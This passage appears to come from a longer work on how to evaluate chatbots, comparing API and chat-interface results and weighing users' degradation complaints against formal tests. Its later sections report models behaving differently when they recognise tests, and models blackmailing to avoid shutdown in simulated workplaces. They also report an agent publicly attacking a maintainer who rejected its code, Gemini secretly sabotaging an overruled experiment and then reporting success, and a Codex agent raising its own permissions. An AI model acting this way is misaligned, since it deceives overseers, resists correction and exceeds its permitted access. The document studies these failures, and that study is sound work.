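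Her percentages would still describe only the errors she had written, and she would probably have submitted those errors through the API, as most evaluators do. Two research teams have measured how closely API results match those from the chat interface.

### Exam questions sent by two routes

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues at Stanford compared three providers' APIs with their chat interfaces. They tested two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash on two settings. Between March and May 2026, they put the same questions from nine benchmarks to each of these seven systems, five times through the API and five times through the chat interface. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API (95 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6), and all seven systems did better that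 way, by 1.9 to 4.6 points.

| Benchmark | What it tests | API score (%) | Chat interface score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 99.0 | 98.6 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation of a scene | 94.4 | 93.5 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 94.7 | 93.2 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 98.7 | 97.0 |
| BBQ | Answering without relying on stereotypes | 93.3 | 91.1 |
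| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 92.0 | 89.1 |
| AA-Omniscience | Specialist facts | 49.9 | 46.0 |
| WinoGrande | Working out who or what a sentence refers to | 93.8 | 88.5 |
| AITA | Not siding with whoever is asking | 79.1 | 67.2 |

The largest gap between API and chat results is on AITA, a test of sycophancy. The other eight gaps average about 2.4 points. AITA uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. It pairs each post with a version that reverses the roles, so that the poster is in the wrong. A system fails if it tells both posters that they did nothing wrong. The systems failed on about 21 per cent of pairs by API and about 33 per cent in the chat interface. Claude Haiku 4.5's failure rate rose from 27 to 56 per cent. Testing only by API would therefore have understated how sycophantic most of these products are in use.

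The interfaces were also less consistent. Two attempts at the same question gave the same result, right or wrong, 96.9 per cent of the time by API and 94.8 per cent in the interface. This finding is partly a consequence of the first. If a system answers a question correctly with probability *p*, two attempts agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²,

which is 1 when the system is always right and 0.5 when it is right half the time. A system that starts to miss some questions it used to get right will therefore usually become less consistent as well.

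### What the controls removed

Things other than the product could make the two sets of answers differ, so the researchers removed as many as they could. They used one network and one subscription level per provider, and started each trial with a new browser profile. Once every session was ready, their software submitted the question by both routes within seconds, so an update was unlikely to fall between the two. They turned off memory and chat history, as well as search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini's search cannot be turned off, so they began every Gemini prompt with a request not to search. The same software graded both sets of answers as plain text. One of the researchers checked 1,280 of its readings, mostly of answers marked wrong, and agreed with 98.7 per cent of them.

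Wang and colleagues contradict themselves about whether they asked each question in a new chat. They say they did, but later describe the main runs as sending all 200 BBQ questions in one session, so later questions came with the earlier conversation as context. When they reran BBQ on two systems with a fresh request for each question, the scores changed by less than one point. This is reassuring for BBQ but less so for AITA, where a verdict on one quarrel might influence the next.

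The controls also made the chatbots less like the ones people use. Many users leave memory and search on, and hardly any include 25 solved science questions before asking their own, as the ARC prompts do. The ChatGPT tests used Enterprise accounts, which few members of the public have. The 3.4-point gap therefore applies to a product answering exam questions with memory and search off. With search on, the product might well beat the API on specialist facts.

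### Copying the system prompt

The system prompt might explain the gap, since the chat interface adds one and the API by default doesn't. The researchers took system prompts that had circulated online for five of the systems and added them before the API questions. Consistency fell to roughly the interface's level, but the accuracy gap did not close. They report that the average size of the gap, ignoring direction, went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Their detailed results give about 3.8 and 4.2 points instead, which supports the same conclusion.

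Adding the copied prompt moved some API scores further from the interface scores and pushed others past them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79 per cent on AITA by API and 68 in the interface, and the copied prompt raised its API score to 88. Gemini on its faster setting scored 86 by API and 67 in the interface, and the copied prompt lowered its API score to 56. Circulated prompts may be incomplete or out of date, so the experiment doesn't rule out the real prompts as a cause of the gap, but it shows that an outsider can't reproduce the chatbot by adding a prompt found online to the API. The team also varied the randomness of the answers and the amount of reasoning on two benchmarks, and neither explained the gap.

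No outsider can confirm that the API and the chat interface run the same model. The researchers matched them by name and documentation, but a provider could use a slightly different version in the chat interface. Part of the gap would then come from differences between the two models. This matters for explaining the gap, but not for deciding whether an API score describes the product.

The abstract misleadingly compares the effect of changing route to "downgrading a full model version". By API, GPT-5.3 and the newer GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off differed by 4.5 points on average, ignoring direction. But the older version scored higher on eight of the nine benchmarks, so downgrading would mostly have raised the scores.

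Systems can rank differently through the API and in the interface. On BBQ, GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.3 through the API but worse in the interface. Across the nine benchmarks, the correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 would mean an identical order. It was only 0.11 on MMLU, where all the systems scored between about 92 and 96 per cent, and 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where they ranged from about 12 to 63. An API test can therefore show a large difference in knowledge between two products, but it can't establish which is better when they are nearly equal.

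### Twenty turns with a deluded user

Sam Paech's SpiralBench resembles the personal conversations that worry the public more closely than exam questions do. The benchmark runs entirely through an API, with one model playing a trusting, suggestible user for 20 turns. Each conversation starts from one of 30 opening messages about subjects such as conspiracies, AI consciousness or a manic burst of energy. GPT-5 then marks each of the tested model's replies for nine behaviours, including pushing back, flattering the user and treating a delusion as true.

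In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran SpiralBench conversations in ChatGPT's chat window. The team, which included Paech and the Princeton sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, chose 14 of the benchmark's opening messages. In one, a user who has slept two hours reports that lifts keep stopping at the right floor and asks for a plan to use this "alignment". Kimi K2, an open model, played the user, and research assistants copied messages between it and ChatGPT. The team tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 this way, then repeated the test through the API, producing 56 conversations and 1,120 replies in total.

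Two student assistants graded every reply for four harmful and four helpful behaviours. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and one reply could contain several instances. The scores below are averages per reply.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, chat interface | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, chat interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviour | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Treating delusions as true | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
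| All helpful behaviour | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface. GPT-5 was slightly worse in the chat interface, by 0.31, but the standard errors on its two scores are 0.65 and 0.42, so the difference could easily be chance. The GPT-4o result is much harder to dismiss as chance, even with only 14 conversations on each side.

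Kimi K2 wrote each message in response to the last reply, so the two routes received identical text only at the start. For delusions and escalation, at least, GPT-4o was already worse through the API in the opening turns and the two routes had converged by about the fifteenth, so the gap was not a small early difference that grew with every turn.

A likelier explanation is that ChatGPT sometimes switched models. OpenAI had announced that it might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that the API did the same. One assistant noted that a GPT-4o conversation in the chat window "seemed more like the behavior of gpt 5 than 4o". If ChatGPT did switch, the interface scores partly reflect another model's behavior, though they still show what a user who selected GPT-4o would have got.

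The precise scores make the grading look more reliable than it was. The two assistants' marks had a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviours and 0.52 for total harmful and helpful behaviour. The correlation was 0.68 for suggesting outside help, so the study is a fair guide to that behaviour, but it was only 0.09 for harmful advice, on which the study is nearly useless. Random disagreements partly cancel out over the 280 replies in each column, and the main results were the same whichever grader the researchers used. But the assistants' notes show that they knew which model they were grading, and some may have expected GPT-5 to do better.

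The simulated user, played by Kimi K2, also behaved oddly. Kimi K2 was instructed not to pretend to do things in the real world, yet in one conversation it wrote as though it had called a crisis line and was still chatting from the ambulance and then the hospital. GPT-5 went along with the pretense. The researchers take this as a sign that chatbots aren't grounded in reality, but it is just as much a fault in the simulation.

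GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o both through the API and in the chat interface, but its relative advantage was smaller in the chat interface. GPT-4o's harmful score was about six and a half times GPT-5's through the API and about three times GPT-5's in the chat interface.

The Stanford and Princeton results together show that researchers cannot correct an API result by adding or subtracting a standard amount. Most systems in the first study behaved worse in the interface, whereas GPT-4o in the second behaved better there. The same problem applies to results from API tests with invented users, including the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 53 per cent and Weilnhammer and colleagues' scores.

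### A copy of Amazon's shopping assistant

When a chatbot has no public API, an outsider can type questions into the product by hand, or build a copy by giving a publicly available model what seems to be the chatbot's system prompt. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tried both to find out whether Rufus, the assistant in Amazon's shopping app, served speakers of some English dialects worse than others.

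The researchers started with example questions published by Amazon, such as whether a jacket is machine washable. Software rewrote these in five dialects, including African American, Indian and Singaporean English, and at several levels of formality, which gave 720 prompts. The researchers entered each one into Rufus by hand and noted when its answers were wrong or unsure. When a question about a product contained the verb "to be", Rufus answered incorrectly in 6 of 108 cases. When the question left the verb out, as in "This jacket machine washable?", Rufus searched for other products instead of answering in 25 of 36 cases. Leaving out the verb is grammatical in African American and Singaporean English.

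For the copy, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a system prompt that someone had posted online as Rufus's. They couldn't verify that the prompt was genuine, and Amazon says that Rufus runs on a model of its own. The copy and Rufus agreed more than 90 per cent of the time on whether to express uncertainty, but two chatbots that each expressed uncertainty at random 5 per cent of the time would also agree about 90 per cent of the time. However, like Rufus, the copy expressed uncertainty more often with the minority dialects.

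The copy had no access to Amazon's catalogue, so Harvey and colleagues couldn't use it to check whether answers about products were correct. It would therefore not have revealed the fault with the missing verb. They advise auditors to build a copy only when the underlying model and system prompt are known, to check it against the real chatbot, and not to judge it on anything the missing parts are meant to control. For example, the tutoring chatbot Khanmigo uses a calculator, so an arithmetic error in a copy without one would not be evidence about the original's arithmetic.

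### The same question from different people

Even the real product can answer people differently, because a chatbot with a memory feature can use stored information about the person asking. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), Angelina Wang, Daniel Ho and Sanmi Koyejo had 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini put set questions to the chatbots from their own accounts. The same question could get markedly different answers in two people's accounts, and both could differ from the answer given by a model with no information about either person.

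Some of the variation between the answers different people receive would also appear if one person asked the same question twice. To measure the effect of personalisation, researchers need to collect several answers to the same question from each account and compare the differences between accounts with the differences within each account.

The two studies of chat interfaces deliberately excluded the effects of memory. The Stanford team switched memory off, and the Princeton team used ChatGPT's temporary chats so that one conversation couldn't affect the next. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that memory makes a chatbot more likely to reinforce delusions, but they couldn't test this. Reporters who pose as teenagers have the same difficulty because their accounts are new, but donated chat histories avoid it.

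### Keeping up with a product that changes

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October 2025 with SpiralBench's from mid-August, using the same 14 opening messages. GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in August, and about the reverse in October. GPT-5 did the grading for this comparison, so it lacks the human check the other results have. But GPT-4o's scores hardly changed between the two dates, which makes it unlikely that the test had changed.

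The researchers sent their messages to the same API address on both dates. Its name ended in "latest", and OpenAI's documentation says it points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses, so some change was likely. The August result remains true of the August version, and a reader who knows the date can treat it accordingly, so Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that safety testing is "practically for naught" if a product can change the next day. But two measurements can't show whether GPT-5 changed overnight or gradually over seven weeks.

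Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already tracked models more closely. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025), Sarah Cen, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost daily from July to November 2024. They varied the wording systematically, for instance by saying that the person asking belonged to a particular group, and published the data. With these data they could examine how answers changed over the campaign, what assumptions about the candidates the answers appeared to reflect, and which winner they implicitly predicted.

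Testing a chatbot daily, rather than just twice, lets researchers date a change to within a day or two and compare it with announced updates. They can also see how much the answers vary in a week when nothing has happened, which they need to know before calling a shift unusual. Users sometimes notice a change before any test detects it, but they seldom have a record of how the chatbot answered the same question the week before.

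The drawback is that somebody has to choose the questions in advance. A list written in early July 2024 would have treated Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, but he withdrew on 21 July. Asking the same questions in chat windows would also be slow. The Stanford team released software that could do it, but limited itself to 150 questions every three hours to avoid burdening the providers. At that pace, 12,000 questions would take ten days, so a daily check would need a much shorter list. The team also warns that providers' terms may forbid automated use.

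### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, even a carefully measured formal evaluation will make the product look safer than it is.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from each source, and asked how likely each was to be a test. A model's score was the chance that it would give a randomly chosen test a higher probability than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both found tests harder to recognise in chats than in transcripts of agents carrying out tasks.

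Recognising a test when asked is different from noticing one unprompted. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported that the model remarked on being tested in about 13 per cent of the conversations in an automated audit. It probably noticed more often than that, since a model can recognise a test without saying so. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the outside testers at Apollo Research saw so much of this awareness in an early version that they doubted their tests could show much about the model's alignment without substantial further work. The card gave no comparable percentage from Apollo's tests.

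There is also evidence that awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI varied this awareness and found that models took fewer covert actions when it was higher. The models were acting as agents in contrived situations, and the size of the effect in ordinary chats is unknown.

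Ordinary conversations may avoid the problem because they are not tests and seldom look like them. People make typos, change the subject, refer to what they said last week and ask for things that can't be scored. A benchmark question with four lettered options is easy to recognize as a test. SpiralBench instructs its simulated user to write in lower case and vary the length of its messages, in an attempt to disguise the test.

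A model can mistake ordinary use for a test, as Gemini did in one of the incidents that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience collected. A real teenager who gives her age and then asks about suicide methods may also look like an evaluator's invention, and could get the careful answer meant for a test. A reporter who stages a conversation to work through a list of risky subjects in an hour is conducting a test, and the model may detect this even in the chat window.

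Conversations that took place before anyone planned to study them are the best protection against evaluation awareness. With permission, a researcher can also have the model continue a real conversation from its opening. The model could still detect that someone had copied the text into a different setting, but it would have fewer clues than in a benchmark.

### Whether model tests can support claims about products

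Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that the difficulty is one of logic. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*),

where *M* is the model, *S* is everything the provider puts around it, such as prompts, memory, search and the interface, and *C* is the setting, including who uses it and who supervises it. Their example is two medical products built on the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model. The other first makes the model ask about the patient's history, medication and allergies. The products behave differently although *M* is identical, so no test of *M* alone can tell them apart.

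One experiment used 180 transcripts from three models, each tested under four arrangements that ranged from a plain chatbot to one with instructions to help the user check the answer. Two coders who didn't know which arrangement each transcript came from scored that help from 0 to 2. With the checking instructions, Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four arrangements. An evaluator therefore can't assume that instructions will affect one model as they affect another.

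GPT-4o's flat score calls for some caution because there were only about 15 transcripts for each model under each arrangement, and a three-step scale can miss a modest improvement. The experiment also varied instructions in a controlled test rather than comparing real products, so it shows that *S* can matter a great deal but doesn't measure how much it matters in ChatGPT or Claude as the public uses them.

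The logical argument is correct, but it proves less than the title may suggest. It shows that *M* doesn't determine *B*, but a test of *M* could still predict *B* well if *S* and *C* changed the behaviour only slightly. How well model tests predict a product's behaviour has to be measured separately for each kind of behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that models' rankings on specialist knowledge were almost the same in the API and the product, while API results for sycophancy carried over badly. A model's failure on a hard chemistry question through the API is therefore decent evidence that the chatbot will fail too, unless it can search for the answer, but its refusal to flatter through the API is much weaker evidence that the chatbot will refuse as well.

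Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that tests of models are cheap, repeatable and easy to compare between companies, but argue that the field too often prefers comparability to validity. They propose tests that hold the surrounding instructions fixed and report those instructions. They also examined 16 benchmarks and found none that scored whether an answer helps the user check it. Part of their scoring scheme comes from their own earlier work, so a different scheme would have found different omissions. But accuracy scores don't show whether users can check an answer, and watching people use the chatbot is a good way to find out.

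The same argument applies to a transcript from the chat interface, which records one combination of *M*, *S* and *C* that the reader usually can't identify.

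## Cases where users' reports and formal tests agreed or disagreed

Users who complain that a chatbot has got worse are describing the whole product, usually without knowing which part changed. The provider tests particular parts under conditions it chooses. In a few cases, the users' reports and the tests conflicted, and someone later found out why. Researchers can use these cases to examine when users' reports are reliable.

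### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began sending an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT flattered them whatever they typed. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, describes one person who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that something was wrong with the model's behavior. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

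OpenAI first blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback, an explanation the developer Willison (2025) called "relatively thin". Its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes what the company knew before the release. Offline evaluations, run on stored prompts, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which the company examined ratings and usage from a small number of users who tried the new version. But some of the experts who chat informally with each new model had said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

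None of the tests that OpenAI required before launch measured sycophancy. The A/B test measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like it when someone agrees with them, so a more flattering model was likely to do well. The training had the same weakness because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Running the same A/B test on more users would probably have made the company more confident in the model without revealing the sycophancy.

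The episode is limited evidence for the testers' intuition, because they hadn't explicitly reported sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI also doesn't say how often its testers feel a model is slightly off before a release that turns out well. If they say so about most releases, the warning carried little information. The public complaints were more specific because people posted the flattering replies, and anyone who had used ChatGPT the week before could compare them with its earlier ones.

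### Degraded answers from Claude

In early August 2025, some users began reporting that Anthropic's Claude was giving worse answers. At first, Anthropic couldn't tell these reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the reports to three faults in the systems that run the model.

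From 5 August, software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, at first 0.8 per cent, to servers configured for much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change to the way Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour on 31 August. A faulty setting introduced on 25 August occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Another change around the same date triggered a bug that could exclude the most probable next word.

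Anthropic's evaluations didn't pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still reach the right final answer. The tests were also noisy, and the fault was intermittent. Engineers had few examples to study because privacy rules limited their access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

The faults also led users to give conflicting reports. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too, so one person could get a run of bad answers while another got none. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the affected period had at least one message misrouted. A user who answered a complaint by saying that Claude worked well could therefore have been right without casting doubt on the complaint.

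Some of the early complaints may still have been about ordinary mistakes, since the routing fault affected about one Sonnet 4 request in 125 for most of August. Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Its account of the bugs is detailed enough to be credible, but outsiders can't check the denial.

Complaints about Claude Code rose again in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes in the product.

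| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent to users |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| System prompt instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Worse coding |

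Neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use initially reproduced the problems. Many staff were not using exactly the version the public had, and two unrelated changes hid the deletion bug from people who tried to find it. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of testing. When the company later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop.

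The change in reasoning effort was a different sort of disagreement. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster, and the company considered this a good trade-off. Users disagreed, so the company had misjudged what they wanted even though its tests had measured the effect.

None of the changes affected the API, so an outside researcher who tested the models through it would have found nothing wrong and might have concluded that users were imagining the problems. Willison (2026) observed that the problems were real but that the models had not caused them.

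### Goblins and ghosts

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users' complaints that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar led the company to check for verbal tics after the model's launch in November 2025. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI gives no starting rate, so the words may still have been rare.

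ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found it concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT then offered. This personality produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, which made them nearly 80 times as frequent per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI found that a reward used to train the personality tended to favour answers that mentioned the creatures, and that the habit had spread to answers without the personality. Users had noticed something odd in how the model wrote, but only OpenAI could trace it to a training reward.

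Complaints about OpenAI's Codex increased around the release of a new model on 15 September 2025, although neither the team's own use nor its main product measures showed a problem. Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that a week's full-time investigation had found several small faults but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and accuracy fell when Codex repeatedly summarised a long session to save space. A bug that could make Codex switch languages mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions.

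Users had also complained that tasks took much longer, whereas the team's measurements showed that response times had improved. Both could be true, because in a few sessions the agent had retried a task with longer and longer time limits, which would make the task slow even if each response arrived quickly. Users were also connecting more external tools to Codex over time, and simpler setups did better in the team's tests, so some of the decline may have come from users' own setups. Tibo doesn't estimate how much each cause contributed to the complaints.

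Individual reports of decline are also hard to interpret because a real fault and the novelty wearing off could leave a user with the same impression. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user says the "extraordinarily impressive" model of the first days has disappeared. According to a later reply, OpenAI has released a fix, which makes a fault more likely but does not show that it caused this user's trouble.

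### ChatGPT's winter break

In December 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy and was refusing to complete tasks. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and said the change wasn't intentional. Some users suggested that the model had learned from human writing that people do less work in December, and was doing less itself because it had access to the date.

Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, tested the idea that ChatGPT gets lazier over the holidays by telling GPT-4 Turbo that it was either May or December. The answers were about 5 per cent shorter in December, according to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*. CIO Dive noted that some users had trouble reproducing the result. Failing to reproduce it doesn't settle the matter unless the test includes many answers, because the length of a chatbot's answers can easily vary by more than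 5 per cent between attempts.

Lynch's test was better than a complaint because he changed only the date, but it compared just two months. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with every date in 2024, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. The date affected accuracy. Between a model's best and worst dates, scores differed by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on arithmetic problems. These are the extremes of a whole year, so scores on two randomly chosen dates would usually differ by less.

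But the researchers found no seasonal pattern. Across 27 combinations of model and multiple-choice test, the median correlation between accuracy and the date's position in the year was 0.02. When they compared two models on the same test, a given date moved both scores in the same direction 51 per cent of the time, about as often as expected by chance. Changing the date shifted the scores much as rewording the system prompt did.

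Comparing one May prompt with one December prompt may therefore show a real, repeatable difference that has nothing to do with winter. Lynch would have needed many dates in each month to test the seasonal claim. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured accuracy rather than length, and didn't test GPT-4 Turbo, so they haven't ruled out a December effect on that model. Even a real 5 per cent effect would hardly explain why ChatGPT refused to finish tasks.

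The evidence that ChatGPT was lazy is stronger than the evidence for the explanation. Fortune (2024) reported in February that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said ChatGPT should now be much less lazy, which suggests the company thought there had been something to fix.

### Five hundred prime numbers

Many users also believed in the first half of 2023 that GPT-4 was getting worse, and a formal study in July appeared to prove them right. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley had asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent.

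Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out in their newsletter AI Snake Oil that all 500 numbers were prime. They tested the same versions on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". On a test made up of primes, this change in the usual answer looked like a collapse in mathematical ability.

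The October revision of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) added 500 composite numbers. The scores for each kind of number can be calculated from the published breakdown of answers.

| GPT-4 version | Primes correct (%) | Composites correct (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6 | 70.4 | 84.0 |
| June 2023 | 2.4 | 99.8 | 51.1 |

If a share *π* of the test numbers are prime, and a model gets a share *a* of the primes and a share *b* of the composites right, its accuracy is

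*πa* + (1 − *π*)*b*.

The original study set *π* to 1. With *π* at 0, GPT-4 would have appeared to improve from 70.4 to 99.8 per cent between the same two versions.

The March version's 70.4 per cent seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who found that it called almost everything prime. The results probably differ because the two teams chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30 to remove easy cases. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites end in an even digit or a 5. A model that labelled numbers with those endings composite and all others prime would score about 67 per cent on composites without doing any division.

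Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which it mostly acquires in initial training, from its behaviour, which providers adjust regularly afterwards. They saw evidence of changed behaviour but none of lost capability. Both versions had instructions to think step by step, but the June version usually ignored them, and its answers averaged about four characters, down from 638. The study had also marked down code when the June version added text around it. Someone copying code from a chat window would barely notice the extra text, but a program that ran the reply automatically would fail.

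This is a good criticism of the study, but it only partly answers users' complaints. As AI Snake Oil acknowledges, a person whose carefully worded prompts have stopped working has a worse product, even if other prompts would restore the old performance. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention the sceptics' preferred explanation, that people notice more of a chatbot's limitations the more they use it. The prime-number test couldn't distinguish between these possibilities, because no user had complained about prime numbers.

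### Political questionnaires

In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) turned from the prime-number dispute to whether ChatGPT has a liberal bias. Researchers had often tested this with questionnaires designed for people, such as the Political Compass Test, in which respondents agree or disagree with 62 statements. Chatbots often decline to choose, so researchers added instructions that forced them to.

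Röttger and colleagues' *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) examined the practice of forcing models to pick an option in response to political statements. The study found that models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced to choose, and different answers again when they could write freely about a statement. The answers also depended on how the researchers forced the choice and on small changes in the wording of the statements. A forced answer is therefore poor evidence of what a chatbot writes when somebody asks it for help with an essay on taxation.

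Questionnaire results can also be hard to compare over time. Chen and colleagues put 1,506 opinion survey questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4, such as whether the United States would become more or less important in the world over 30 years. The March version answered nearly 98 per cent, and the June version answered fewer than a quarter. A political score for June would have been based only on the questions the model still answered, so a shift in the score could have come from a change in which questions it refused.

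A bad method can still give a roughly correct answer. Röttger and another group later built IssueBench (2025), a set of 2.49 million prompts that combine 212 political issues with the kinds of writing requests real users make. They found consistent leanings in the ten models they tested, and on some issues all ten were closer to the opinions of Democratic voters in the United States than to those of Republican voters. Users who complain about slant are usually reacting to text written for requests like these, so IssueBench is a much fairer check on their complaints than a questionnaire.

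### Behaviour that appeared in tests first

Tests of AI agents have sometimes produced misconduct before anyone reported similar behavior in ordinary use. In experiments published in 2025, Anthropic and others placed models in invented workplaces where, for example, a model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, and some did. Later, after a matplotlib maintainer rejected an agent's code, the agent published a post attacking him. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) call that incident a "real-world warning sign" in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*.

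The two cases match only loosely. In both, an agent used a person's reputation against him when he stood in its way. But the simulated model made a threat to prevent its own shutdown, whereas the matplotlib agent published its attack openly after its code contribution was rejected. The incident supports the general worry that agents may pressure people who obstruct them, but it doesn't confirm that they will resort to blackmail.

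One of the newer tests simulates a research project in which a manager has overruled the model's objection to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened secretly in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it replaced a file with zeros, so that the training ran normally but the experiment had no effect, and then reported success. Kimi K2.6 intervened secretly in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models never did, although all of them sometimes interfered openly.

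The closest parallel from ordinary use is probably the Codex agent in *Scheming in the wild* that raised its own permissions to write a file. Both agents bypassed a restriction, but there is no evidence that Codex objected to its task. Lynch and colleagues stress that their scenarios aren't real incidents. They searched for failures and refined this scenario on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rates can't be used to rank the models fairly. Gemini's output also mentioned in 12 of the 20 runs that the situation might be a test.

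### Which reports deserved belief

Users in these episodes were better at noticing a change than at explaining it. A report such as "ChatGPT won't finish my code" is therefore more credible than an explanation such as "ChatGPT thinks it is winter", even when both come from the same person.

The number of complaints is weak evidence that a model has become worse. Many people thought that GPT-4 had declined in 2023, but people who read the same forums aren't independent witnesses, and after hearing a rumour they can mistake ordinary errors for decline. Reports of the same specific fault from several strangers are more convincing. Thai characters in an English answer are better evidence than a general feeling that Claude has become stupid, because ordinary variation in quality seldom produces them.

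A sudden start to complaints also helps show that a model has changed. Complaints about GPT-4o, for example, followed the update within days. But a lack of a sudden start is little evidence against a change. The three changes to Claude Code reached different users on different dates, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. A start date can also suggest the wrong cause, since complaints that begin in December coincide with winter whatever caused them.

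Saved conversations helped the investigators most. Anthropic says it was able to find the faults in Claude Code because users submitted feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. OpenAI's Codex team changed its feedback tool so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that produced it.

Users can rarely go back to the earlier version of a chatbot, so they have to compare the current one with their memory of it, which is unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor could check the prime-number claim because OpenAI still offered both versions through the API. An ordinary user can do a more limited version of this check by saving a few prompts with their dated answers, then repeating the prompts several times in new conversations when something seems wrong.

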